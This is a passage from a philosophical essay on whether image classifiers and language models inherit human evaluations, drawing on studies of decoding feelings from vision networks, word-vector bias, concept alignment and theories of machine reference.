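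Johnson argues more generally, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, that values shape the design of a program itself, not only its data and the decisions people base on its outputs. She starts from the fact that examples never settle which general rule a program should learn from them. If every narwhal in the training pictures is surrounded by ice, for instance, a program could do equally well on those pictures by relying on the tusk or on the ice, so something other than the pictures has to favour one rule over the other.

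Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, replies that some arguments of this kind are too hasty, because builders can have purely epistemic reasons for their choices, such as expecting one rule to be right about more new pictures. But he agrees that acting on such reasons also involves other values. For example, a program that relies on ice will miss narwhals in open water. The builders could prevent this by collecting more photographs, but whether that is worth the time and money depends partly on how much harm the misses would do.

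## What trained networks pick up about value

Builders choose a classifier's labels and thresholds, if only by accepting the defaults. But a network also learns things from its examples that nobody set out to teach it, and some of these could concern value. If a network trained only to name objects contained information about what people find pleasant or beautiful, the inheritance argument would look stronger, because the people who supplied the labels would be an obvious source of that information.

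When a trained network processes a picture, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a *learned representation* of the picture. Probably no single number in the list stands for pleasantness, but researchers can look for a formula that uses the whole list to predict how people will feel about the picture.

### Predicting feelings from pictures

In *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) looked for such formulas in 180 vision networks, none of which had been trained to predict feelings. Their main test used 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes. Hundreds of people had rated the photographs for valence, beauty and arousal, which is how strongly a picture stirs the viewer, pleasantly or not.

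For each layer of a network, the researchers fitted a linear formula, which multiplies every number in the list by a weight and adds the results. They fitted it to the average ratings of 899 photographs, used it to predict the rating of the remaining one, and repeated this for every photograph. A formula that had only memorised the ratings would fail this test. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual ratings, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

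Of the 180 networks, 72 had learned to recognise objects from ImageNet's labelled pictures. These are their average results, using the best layer of each network:

| Rating | Mean correlation | Share of explainable variation | Share of raters less typical of the group than the average network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.688 | 51% | 78% |
| Valence | 0.663 | 45% | 17% |
| Beauty | 0.746 | 57% | 74% |

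For valence, the predictions correlate with the average ratings at 0.663, so they account for about 44% of the variation in those ratings (0.663² ≈ 0.44). Because the average ratings are slightly unreliable, even a perfect predictor could account for only about 98% of the variation. The predictions therefore account for about 45% of the variation that could be predicted (0.44 / 0.98 ≈ 0.45).

The article's subtitle claims "a majority of variance". That is true on average across the ratings, but not for the average network's predictions of valence. The last column of the table shows that asking a member of a group is usually a better way to find out how pleasant the group will find a picture than using one of these formulas. Still, the networks do surprisingly well for programs that have only learned to name things, and the best purely visual network accounted for 73% of the explainable variation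 across all the ratings.

Training greatly improved the networks' predictions. Conwell and colleagues compared each of the 72 networks with a copy that had the same design but random weights, because a formula might predict the ratings well from any network that gave it enough numbers. Every trained network predicted every rating better than its copy did. The average difference was 7.43 in standardised units, where 0.8 already counts as large. The deepest layers of the trained networks also gave the best predictions. These results don't show which part of the training matters.

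### Taking away the labels

ImageNet's labels seem a likely source of what trained networks pick up about value. A network that has learned from human labels to distinguish weapons from faces has also separated things that people feel very differently about.

Conwell and colleagues could test this because 22 of their networks had learned from ImageNet's pictures without the annotators' labels. In one common method for doing this, a program makes two altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours. The network then learns to represent copies of the same picture similarly and copies of different pictures differently.

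The networks trained without labels predicted people's ratings as well as those trained with labels. The mean correlations were 0.688 and 0.685 respectively, a difference well within what chance would produce.

This counts against the inheritance argument. If a network got its information about people's feelings from labels, a network trained without labels should have much less of it.

This result doesn't show that categories are irrelevant, because a network trained without labels may learn to separate kinds of things on its own, as Conwell and colleagues point out. They also compared 24 networks with the same design, trained on the same 4.5 million pictures of indoor scenes but each for a different task, such as finding edges or estimating distances. The two that best predicted people's ratings had learned to classify objects and scenes. Categories could help predict ratings without containing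 any evaluation. Anyone who knows that one picture shows a puppy and another a landmine can guess which one people will like, even if *landmine* is a purely descriptive word.

Human choices also shaped the training data of networks that never saw a label, because people took the pictures and assembled the collection. ImageNet's builders searched for pictures by category, and photographers generally photograph things that interest them. The best network trained without labels learned from a billion pictures, far more than ImageNet contains, and accounted for 69% of the explainable variation. The best one trained with labels accounted for 73%, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the two. If these networks picked up human preferences, they more likely got them from the pictures than from the labels. That would be another case of the selection reading, because people's interests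 determine what they photograph.

Training on captions may improve the predictions. The most accurate network, which OpenAI had trained on pictures and their captions, accounted for 87% of the explainable variation. Conwell and colleagues suggest that captions such as "a picture of a beautiful sunset" could give such a network direct information about what people like. But OpenAI had used 400 million pictures, so the network's advantage might come from being trained on more pictures.

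A fairer comparison used nine Facebook networks, all trained on the same pictures. In two of the three designs, networks also trained on captions accounted for four or five percentage points more of the variation than those trained on pictures alone, but in the third there was no reliable difference. So the words people choose for themselves probably give a network some evaluative information, though much less than the headline figure suggests.

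### Information that a network doesn't use

The experiment shows that information about which pictures people like is *decodable* from these networks: someone with access to a network's activity and a great many human ratings can find a formula that connects the two. It does not establish that the networks "know" which pictures people like, or that they use this information for anything.

Suppose a classifier's last layer holds two numbers for each picture: *t*, which measures how much the picture shows of something like a tusk, and *w*, which measures how warm the light is. The classifier's score for *narwhal* is 4*t*. A researcher finds that people like warm light and that the formula 3 + 2*w* predicts their ratings well. It predicts a rating of 4.8 for a photograph taken at sunset, where *w* is 0.9, and 3.4 for one of the same animal on a grey afternoon, where *w* is 0.2. The *narwhal*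 score is the same for both because it doesn't depend on *w*. The researcher can therefore decode people's preferences from this classifier even though they don't affect what it does.

Suppose most of the narwhals in the training pictures were in cold light, so the classifier learned to use 4*t* − *w* instead. It would then use *w*, which predicts people's ratings, but only as evidence about which animal is in the picture. A photo app that put pictures on its front page because *w* was high would come much closer to using *w* as an evaluation.

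To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to change the number inside the network and see how its output changes. Conwell and colleagues didn't need to, because they wanted to know how much of human feeling could come from perception. They describe what the networks have learned as "statistical proxies" of feelings, and they chose networks because networks have no feelings.

The valuation in the experiment comes from the people who rated the photographs. When Conwell and colleagues fitted separate formulas to individual raters, they got different formulas from the same networks for people with different tastes. The formulas predicted some people's ratings much better than others'. For beauty, the average correlation was 0.674 for the most predictable person and slightly below zero for the least predictable.

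The formulas also didn't always carry over from one sort of picture to another. A formula fitted to the beauty of landscapes in one collection predicted it fairly well in another, with a correlation of about 0.46. A formula fitted to faces barely worked on the 900 photographs, with an average correlation of 0.055. If the networks contained a single general measure of beauty, the formulas would probably carry over better, although one fitted to a small set of faces might miss that measure.

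None of the ratings were moral judgments, either. Someone could rate a photograph of a narwhal hunt at dawn as beautiful and still think the hunt is wrong.

### Flowers and insects in text

Researchers had found evaluative information in text some years before. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan studied word vectors, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers. A program had computed 300 numbers for each word from the words that appear near it in 840 billion words of web text. *Rose* and *daisy* appear near similar words, so their vectors are similar.

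The researchers wanted to see whether the vectors reproduced the results of the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can. People are quicker when flowers share a category with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are swapped. Psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how closely people associate the paired categories.

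For word vectors, Caliskan and colleagues replaced speed with the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A word's association with pleasantness is its average cosine with a list of pleasant words minus its average cosine with a list of unpleasant ones. With invented figures for four words, it works like this:

| Word | Average cosine with pleasant words | Average cosine with unpleasant words | Association |
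|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| daisy | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| wasp | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| maggot | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.30 |

The flowers have an average association of 0.20 and the insects −0.20, so the difference is 0.40. Dividing this by the standard deviation of all four associations, about 0.224, gives an effect size of 1.79. The highest possible value is 2. Using real data for 25 flower words and 25 insect words, Caliskan and colleagues got 1.50. The original experiment with 32 people found 1.35, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because the first is calculated from differences among words and the second from people's reaction times.

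Bryson (2017) warned against summing up such a result as "people find flowers more pleasant than insects", since the test measures both pairings together. For example, if every association in the table of invented figures were 0.40 higher, even *maggot* would be slightly closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, but the effect size would still be 1.79.

The same measure also detected prejudice. Names common among European Americans were closer to the pleasant words than names common among African Americans were, with an effect size of 1.41. The measure picked up facts as well. An occupation's association with words for women correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in that occupation in the United States. The vectors hold attitudes, prejudices and employment statistics in the same form, with no marker to distinguish them.

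They don't separate moral from other evaluations either. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier draft of the same work, lists the words. The pleasant words include *honest* and *loyal* but also *diamond* and *vacation*, and the unpleasant words include both *murder* and *vomit*. A word might be close to the unpleasant list because people condemn the thing or because it makes them feel sick. The researchers call the associations of flowers and insects "morally neutral".

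The draft led to a dispute relevant to the content reading. In a blog post about the findings, Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, Narayanan wrote that "bias is meaning". The computer scientist Hal Daumé III objected in the comments that although *doctor* may be correlated with men, being male is not part of the word's meaning. Bryson conceded that calling all bias meaning might go too far, but held that a term's meaning is exactly the expectations people have for its use.

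If Bryson is right, and people expect to find *rose* near *love*, then something pleasant is part of the meaning of *rose*, and perhaps of *narwhal* too. But on this view evaluation has no special place in meaning, since *narwhal* would also mean something about ice, Canada and unicorns, because those words appear near it. A person who calls a rose ugly and foul-smelling goes against expectations but doesn't contradict herself, whereas someone who calls an act cruel but not bad in any way does seem to contradict herself. Word vectors record that *rose* and *cruel* both appear near evaluative words, but they don't record this difference.

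Word vectors also don't reflect whether a writer agrees with an association. Another reader of the post remarked that a rant against the association between men and programming would probably strengthen it in the vectors. A campaigner who writes that only a fool would call narwhals worthless vermin has still put *narwhals* next to *worthless* and *vermin*.

Narayanan suggested that engineers leave a program's representation of language as it is and change how, or whether, the program acts on it. This assumes that a program can contain an association without using it, as the imaginary narwhal classifier contained information about the warmth of the light but didn't use it.

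Bhatia and Walasek (2023) later went well beyond flowers and insects, using representations learned from text to predict people's attitudes toward thousands of common concepts. This gives some support to a cautious version of the response reading, since people's feelings about everyday things seem to show in what they write. But an attitude toward a thing needn't be part of the meaning of its name.

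### Human-like similarity and moral ratings

A network could be connected to human values less directly, by sorting the world in a way that makes human verdicts easier to learn, even if it contains no verdicts itself. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this idea in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, using 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper and paying for a cup of coffee.

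People in the United States rated how ethical each action was, from 0 to 100, and other participants rated how similar the actions were to each other. The researchers also got similarity scores from 20 language models and measured how well each model's scores matched people's. The correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, so even the most human-like model did not match people very closely.

The researchers then gave each model's similarity scores to a simple learning program, which couldn't change them. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program chose one of ten actions and received a reward close to people's moral rating of that action. It was trained on 25 of the actions, then tested on the other 25 without further learning.

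A simplified calculation shows how similarity helps. Suppose the program has learned that stealing the quarter scores 10 and paying for the coffee scores 75, and must now score a new action, refusing to pay a taxi driver. If it rates the new action as 80% like the theft and 20% like the purchase, it predicts 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 75, or 23. If it reverses those percentages, perhaps because the descriptions of the purchase and the refusal both mention paying for a service, it predicts 62 and may well choose to cheat the driver.

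On the 25 new actions, programs with more human-like similarity scores did better. The match with people's scores correlated at 0.631 with the average moral rating of a program's chosen actions, and at −0.691 with the number of immoral ones (those rated below 50). Performance also improved for every model when the researchers gradually blended its similarity scores with people's, which is better evidence that the scores themselves make the difference.

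The pattern held for most of the other qualities Wynn and colleagues tested, including honesty and fairness. It did not hold for an action's difficulty, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person. During practice, programs with more human-like scores chose slightly more immoral actions. Wynn and colleagues report that most of these actions were just below the cutoff, and that the same programs chose far fewer seriously bad ones.

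As a check, the researchers also tested similarity scores based only on the length of the descriptions. Programs with these scores made about 438 immoral choices in 1,000 rounds with new actions, compared with about 18 for programs that used people's own scores. But human-like similarity isn't best for every task. When programs were rewarded based on description length, the length-based scores worked better during practice. In another test, chatbots chose actions directly, and their match with human similarity scores correlated only weakly with reward (0.1). Most of them made almost no immoral choices, probably because their developers had already trained them to follow human preferences.

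The moral judgments in the main experiment come from the rewards, not from the similarity scores. Suppose someone reverses every rating, so that the theft scores 90 and the purchase 25. With the same similarity scores, the program predicts 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 25, or 77, for cheating the taxi driver. That is 100 minus the old prediction, so whatever helps a program learn people's moral views would help it just as much to learn the opposite views.

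People's moral views may still have affected the similarity scores. Someone who compares theft with refusing to pay a driver may find them similar partly because both are wrong. The scores would then group wrong actions together without indicating that they are wrong. Moral judgment would be expected to influence comparisons of actions like these, but people don't need it to see that a narwhal is more like a beluga than like a parking sign.

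### Concepts before values

Wynn and colleagues' results suggest that a program learns people's values more easily if it represents the world roughly as they do. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, make a stronger claim, that a program may get people's values badly wrong if it doesn't account for the concepts they are using. If a pedestrian waits in a bicycle lane because she doesn't realise what it is, a program that overlooks this may infer that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

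Their main example is Alice, who wants a cup of coffee. She much prefers a small bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but sometimes the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, and she doesn't know she can walk through it. Suppose she makes three trips from different starting points. On two of them, she could reach the bakery only through the building, so she ends up at the fast-food restaurant. On the third, the bakery is easy to reach, and she goes there.

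To see what an observer should conclude, assume that on each trip Alice has a 0.9 chance of going to the best place she thinks she can reach, and a 0.1 chance of going to the other. (These figures are only for illustration.) The probability of her three trips then depends on what she wants and what she knows:

| What Alice prefers | Does she know about the unlocked building? | Probability of her three trips |
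|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 |
| Fast food | No | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 |

A standard program for inferring goals assumes that Alice knows everything relevant, so it uses only the two rows with "yes". With an even prior, it calculates a probability of 0.009/0.090, or 10%, that she prefers the bakery. A program that uses all four rows calculates 0.738/0.900, or 82%, and so reaches the opposite conclusion about what she values from the same behaviour.

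Rane and colleagues found the same thing in simulated mazes, where some walls had gaps that a traveller might not notice. In the hardest case, the program that accounted only for preferences was confidently wrong, while the one that also accounted for what the traveller had noticed was right.

They then showed the routes to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70% correctly worked out what the traveller preferred, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's answers correlated at 0.970 with those of the second program and at 0.757 with those of the first. These correlations are rough because there were only four cases, but people clearly consider what someone else has noticed.

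"Concept" may be the wrong word for what Alice lacks. She presumably has the concept of an unlocked building but doesn't believe that this building is one. Someone who doesn't know what a bicycle lane is would be a better example of lacking a concept, but the mazes test whether people notice gaps in a wall. Rane and colleagues also admit that a program in real life would have countless features to consider, and that they knew in advance which one mattered.

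The argument requires that concepts and values be separable. The second program represents what Alice notices separately from what she wants, and it can revise its estimate of one without changing the other. If every concept included a moral evaluation, nobody could settle the concepts before the values. A defender of the content reading could object that the mathematics assumes this separation and so can't prove it.

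The separation does seem right for parking signs, though. If a driver parks in a space that a sign reserves for people in wheelchairs, a program can't determine whether she is selfish without information about whether she recognised the sign. Even if she did, it also needs information about what she thinks of the rule.

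## What a classifier's outputs mean, and whose meaning it is

According to the inheritance argument, human concepts contain moral judgment, engineers train classifiers on human categories, and so the classifiers' outputs contain moral judgment. This conclusion follows only if training passes on whatever the human concepts contain. That depends on what gives an output such as "narwhal" its meaning, and some philosophers think its only meaning is the one people give it.

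### Swapping two labels

A classifier with four labels produces four scores, and a separate list records that position one is *narwhal* and position four is *parking sign*. If someone swaps those two words, the weights stay the same, but the screen shows "parking sign" when a narwhal swims past the camera.

One could say that the program has started making mistakes. This is the natural description if its outputs have only *derived content*, which is the meaning a state or symbol has only because people interpret it or use it in a certain way. Printed words have derived content, since the same shapes would mean something else, or nothing, if people used them differently. But one could also say that the program detects narwhals as well as ever and that the screen shows the wrong label. This assumes that something inside the program is about narwhals regardless of what anyone writes in the list.

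If outputs have only derived content, "narwhal" on the screen means what the fishing crew means by it, and "parking sign" means what drivers mean by it. An evaluative label keeps its evaluative meaning too. A teacher can use a rubber stamp that says "disgraceful" to condemn an essay. If her two-year-old stamps a pile of essays with it, the word on them still expresses condemnation, but nobody has condemned them.

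On this account, a classifier's output can carry an evaluation, but the evaluation comes from the people who write and read the labels, not from training. Suppose a lawn robot has a classifier with the label *dandelion*, and long after training, its owner changes the label to *weed*. The robot picks out the same plants with the same weights, but the word on its display now expresses disapproval (though not moral disapproval). So if all content is derived, the missing premise is false.

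### What training selects for

Other philosophers think a machine's states can be about things without an interpreter. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) take up a puzzle that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed about older programs, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese can look up one string of shapes and find another. It seems she could go on forever without learning what any of them stands for. Neural networks use vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of symbols, but the puzzle is much the same.

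Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call "grounding". Most of them connect one representation to another, such as a word to a stored image or a database entry, which leaves open what the image or entry is about. They conclude that the puzzle is about *referential* grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it represents.

Their solution draws on theories that explain content by function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these functions are usually what natural selection, or a similar process, selected a thing for. The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) requires a state to stand in the right causal and informational relations to something in the world, and to have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

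Smoke carries information about fire but can't be wrong about it. Some neurons in the visual cortex carry information about edges, and natural selection favoured them because they do. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it has failed to do what it is for, so it makes sense to say that it misrepresents the scene. This evolutionary history provides a standard of correctness, but not a moral one, because a neuron that misfires hasn't wronged anyone.

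A state can also be wrong most of the time and still be about the right thing. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that prey animals may often "detect" predators that aren't there, because a false alarm harms them much less than a miss. The same applies to the fishing monitor, which has a low threshold.

Coelho Mollo and Millière focus mainly on language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model's immediate function is to predict the next word, but they think it can acquire further functions. Developers often train a chatbot on people's rankings of its answers, and the raters favour true answers. Some of the chatbot's internal states then persist through training because they help it produce true statements about the world.

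The same reasoning seems to work for an image classifier. Its immediate function is to match the annotators' labels. But the annotators mostly wrote "narwhal" when the picture contained a narwhal, so training favoured weights that made the classifier respond to narwhals. If the reasoning holds, the output is about narwhals even if nobody reads the screen, and the label in the prankster's list is wrong.

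Coelho Mollo and Millière are more doubtful about CLIP, a program that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. They see no obvious way for this training to give it a function that depends on how the world is. After all, a picture's own caption counts as the right match even if the photographer mistook a beluga for a narwhal. If they are right, and a user offers CLIP the labels *good person* and *bad person*, those words have only the meaning the user gives them. But an ordinary classifier's loss function also counts an annotator's mistake as the right answer. So the two programs may differ in degree, or in what the annotators were trying to do.

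Mistaken labels also make it harder to say what a state has the function of tracking. When experts checked ImageNet pictures labelled *black-footed ferret*, most showed pet ferrets. If most of the training pictures with that label do too, training has favoured weights that respond to pet ferrets. On a function-based account, the output "black-footed ferret" might then mean *pet ferret*.

The output "parking sign" raises a similar difficulty. A resident can forge a plate that looks exactly like the council's, and annotators who see only photographs can't tell the two apart. Training can therefore select only for information about how a plate looks, or about the streets where such plates usually stand. The output may mean only *plate that looks like a parking sign*, because the program's success in training never depended on whether anyone was allowed to park.

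The program would acquire the annotators' evaluations only if training selected for them. Their opinions of narwhals didn't affect their labels, and so didn't affect the weights. Opinions would matter more for a label like *cruel*, because people use the word for acts they condemn. Training on that label might give a state of the program the function of carrying information about cruelty. But carrying the information that an act is cruel is different from condemning the act, since a sadist could use the same information to choose a film.

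Chatbots are a harder case, because their raters also rank answers by moral standards such as harmlessness. A state could survive training because it helps a chatbot meet those standards. But the standards come from the developers' instructions to the raters, and they would have the same effect even if every category the chatbot learned were as descriptive as *narwhal*.

### Whales and sea ice

Two programs can give the same labels for quite different reasons. Suppose again that every narwhal in a training collection is surrounded by sea ice, and that every beluga is in open water. One program learns to go by the animal's skin and shape, and another learns to go by the ice. On 200 new pictures of the same sort, both are right every time. Their builders then collect another 200 pictures, with 50 of each combination:

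| Picture | Program that goes by the animal | Program that goes by the ice |
|---|---|---|
| Narwhal among ice | narwhal | narwhal |
| Narwhal in open water | narwhal | beluga |
| Beluga among ice | beluga | narwhal |
| Beluga in open water | beluga | beluga |

The program that relies on the animal classifies all 200 correctly. The other classifies only 100 correctly, which is no better than guessing, and it would also report a narwhal in a picture of empty ice.

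In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) make a similar point with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of past observations. EQUATION multiplies half the acceleration due to gravity by the square of the time, and ignores air resistance. On one test, LOOK-UP is right 83% of the time and EQUATION 76%. But for a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 2.5², or about 31 metres, while LOOK-UP can't answer unless its table includes that case.

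People who think understanding consists in performing well will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, while those who think it depends on what is inside the program will favour EQUATION. Chen and colleagues endorse neither view. They want anyone who claims that a machine understands something to specify which kind of account they mean, and whether they also require a certain history or conscious experience.

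The January 2026 talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* proposes borrowing the tests that scientists use with animals, infants and patients with brain injuries. According to its abstract, current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. The abstract gives no data, but the program that identifies narwhals by the ice around them shows how this could happen. It might label an empty ice floe a narwhal, which a toddler is unlikely to do, though she may well call a beluga one.

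The meaning of this program's output is less clear. The program responds to ice, but training favoured this response only because the ice appeared alongside narwhals, so its function could be to track either. Philosophers have a similar dispute about frogs, which snap at small dark moving things, most of which are flies. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains that on the function-based view, what would make a monkey's alarm call true is determined by how other monkeys respond to it. This suggests that the monitor's report is about narwhals, because the crew responds by changing course, which is useful only if there are narwhals. But the meaning then depends on what people do with the report, which brings it close to derived content again. A winch that raised the net automatically would avoid this, though people would still have built the winch for a purpose.

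In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of trained networks may be partly or wholly "alien", because a network may track features that helped it in training without sorting things the way people do. Perhaps the program's output means something like *whale-sized patch of sea near ice*. In that case the program hasn't acquired the human concept, so it can't have acquired any evaluation the concept contains.

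But reliance on a bad cue doesn't prove that the concepts differ. A tourist might also identify narwhals by the ice around them. She would have a poor conception of narwhals but could still have the concept, because she would change her mind when a biologist pointed out a narwhal in open water. The program can't correct itself this way after its builders freeze its weights.

### Borrowing a meaning from other speakers

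The tourist has a poor conception of narwhals but can still think about them, partly because others in her community of speakers know more than she does. *Social externalism* is the view that what a person's concept refers to depends partly on what the corresponding word means in their community. This would explain why a patient can be wrong about arthritis and still be thinking about it.

In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, Butlin (2021) uses this view to argue that a chatbot could share people's concepts. His example is a medical chatbot that asks about symptoms and recommends treatment. It has never seen a rash, but Butlin thinks it could have the concept *rash*. He denies that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could have it, because GPT-3's only function was to continue texts, so it needed to represent words, not skin. People could use it to answer medical questions, but its makers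 didn't build it for that.

Butlin describes three ways in which a word could give a concept its content, and thinks that each of them could work for a chatbot:

- People defer to experts. If a chatbot calls a pen mark on someone's arm a tattoo and the user corrects it, the chatbot should change how it uses the word.
- People take it for granted that a word they have picked up refers to the same thing in their own thoughts as in everyone else's.
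- People use each other as instruments. Someone who can't recognise a curlew's call may rely on a friend who mentions curlews whenever she hears one, and her thoughts about curlews then follow the birds by way of the friend.

An image classifier resembles the person who relies on her friend, because its outputs track narwhals through the annotators' labels. It also resembles the person who defers to experts, but only during training, when every wrong answer leads to a correction.

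Butlin also requires a thinker to be able to recombine concepts. Anyone who can think that her skin is red and that a plant is green can also think that her skin is green. A classifier with four labels can output *narwhal* or *beluga*, but it can't represent that there are two narwhals, or that the narwhal has gone. By this standard, it doesn't have the concept *narwhal*, though it may represent narwhals.

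If social externalism did extend to classifiers, the output "narwhal" would refer to the same animals as the biologist's word, even if the program relied on ice to identify them. "Black-footed ferret" would mean the endangered species, so the program trained on pet ferrets would be wrong most of the time. "Parking sign" would mean a sign that the council put up, so the program would be wrong about the forged plate, just as drivers are. Small children say "parking sign" before they know anything about traffic law, and they seem to mean the same signs as their parents.

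Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also start from externalism. One of their examples is SmartCredit, a program that learned from the scores of human credit assessors. According to a review in *Philosophical Quarterly*, they build on the premise that the outputs of such programs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human words, and ask how the outputs get those contents. Cappelen and Dever think that encounters with AI have shown existing theories of meaning to be too "anthropocentric".

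This criticism could help an externalist account for frozen classifiers. Perhaps a person must be willing to accept correction to share a word with experts, but that may be a fact about people rather than about meaning. An externalist could instead point to the program's connections with English. Its builders took the word *narwhal* from English speakers, its annotators applied the word as English speakers do, and the crew reads it that way. On this view, "narwhal" and "parking sign" on the screen would have their ordinary meanings, whatever happens inside the program.

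In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Cappelen and Dever also consider AI systems that may be harder to interpret. Such a system might express contents that human languages lack, or the facts that fix what its words mean might differ from those that fix what human words mean. Eklund points out that whether AI systems really use and understand language is a separate question.

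### Reference, evaluation and attitude

Even if a program shares a word's reference, it doesn't automatically share the word's evaluation. Suppose a classifier sorts descriptions of acts and applies the label *cruel* to exactly the acts that English speakers call cruel. Its builders then rename the label *category 7* and tell nobody the old name. The label still picks out the same acts, but a new user who reads "category 7" won't take it to mean that the act was bad. Butlin uses "content" to mean only reference, so his argument doesn't show whether an evaluation would come with the word.

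If the evaluation is part of what *cruel* means, a program that shares the word's English meaning through the right connection to English speakers would probably share the evaluation too. If Väyrynen is right that the evaluation belongs to how people use the word, the program could share the meaning without the evaluation. Readers would still tend to take "cruel" on a screen as criticism, because they are used to hearing the word that way. The dispute doesn't affect *narwhal*, which has no evaluation to share.

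A speaker can use a word with its full meaning without having the attitude it expresses. A court interpreter translates a witness's answer as "What he did was cruel." Her sentence has the same reference and evaluative meaning as the witness's, but she may think the defendant behaved well. Similarly, the visitor at the hospital can say "We can't park here" without accepting the rule. A program's output could likewise have the full meaning of *cruel* without the program disapproving of anything.

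Could a program lack the concept *cruel* because it has no feelings? Butlin considers a similar objection about headaches. Some philosophers think that certain concepts are available only to those who have had the relevant experience. Butlin replies that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, certainly understood English, which includes words for colours. If he is right, a machine that can't be horrified might still share the concept *cruel*. But McDowell's outsider had feelings and was still supposed to fail with new cases, because she didn't share the community's outlook. If McDowell is right, a machine that no longer had people to defer to might fail for the same reason.

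Some machines have something a little like an attitude. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish statements, which are supposed to fit the world, from goals, which succeed when the world changes to fit them. A robot that pulls up every dandelion it detects has a goal in this sense, so it comes closer to being against dandelions than a classifier does. But that goal comes from the machinery that pulls up the dandelions, not from the classifier. If the robot's owner connected the same classifier to a watering can, the robot would water them instead.

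### Calculating without judging

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith set a higher standard in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what computers do *reckoning* and reserved the word *judgment* for thinking that is committed to the world. A woman who judges that an animal is a narwhal distinguishes the animal from her idea of it. She accepts that her idea must fit the animal, and she cares whether she is right. Smith thought that the AI systems of his day did none of this, however accurate they were.

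In his view, the output "narwhal" is the result of a calculation, and only the crew judges that there is a narwhal. The output "parking sign" is even further from a judgment, because recognising a parking sign involves understanding that drivers consider themselves bound by a rule. Even Hart's extreme observer notices that drivers get tickets, which the classifier does not. Such a system has no views, so it could not inherit an evaluation as a view of its own.

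Smith's account could lend some support to the first premise of the inheritance argument. If all human judgment requires a commitment to getting things right, then even recognising a narwhal has an ethical side, much as Murdoch thought. But being honest about the narwhal is not the same as evaluating it. Smith also thought machines lacked this commitment, so the more human recognition depends on it, the less of that recognition a machine has inherited.

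It is hard to say when a system would count as committed. A monitor could take another picture whenever its probability was close to the threshold, and check the result against sonar. A bored student labelling her three-hundredth photograph may check less carefully. Smith could answer that the student is at least able to care about the difference between a narwhal and a picture of one, whereas the monitor only does more calculating. That seems right about the monitor, but his answer makes judgment depend on a capacity for caring that would be difficult to test for in an unfamiliar kind of machine.

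Smith's view is compatible with a function-based account of reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have states that represent things without understanding anything or having a mind. Neurons that detect edges, for example, don't understand them. A classifier's output could therefore be about narwhals without being anybody's judgment.

### Doubts about reference

Critics think even this goes too far. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that meaning always enters such systems from the people who produce the training data, choose the training goals and interpret the outputs. A thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and he thinks more complicated causes make no difference in principle. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, points out that engineers also choose a simple industrial controller's internal states because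 they guide successful behaviour, and asks how a trained network differs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière can agree that the thermometer understands nothing, since they don't claim that networks do. The point about meaning from outside is harder. They distinguish *how* a state gets its meaning from *whether* it has one without an interpreter. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and can think about it only because others told them about it, but their thoughts are still about uranium. Similarly, a network could depend on people for its meaning without depending on anyone to interpret its outputs.

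This is a good answer about the training data, but it seems weaker about functions. A neuron's function comes from natural selection, which has no purposes, while a classifier's function comes at least partly from what its builders wanted. If the builders' intentions make it a narwhal detector rather than an ice detector, its meaning does depend on how people regard it. If the training history alone determines its function, intentions don't matter, but it is harder to explain why that function is to track narwhals and not ice.

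Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the only relevant kind. But he objects that their conditions give us only one more concept about grounding, because even an accurate description of how a representation connects to the world is another representation. This is true of every theory, and a theory can correctly describe a connection without supplying it. His objection counts against anyone who expects the theory to supply the connection, but Coelho Mollo and Millière want only to say which systems already have it.

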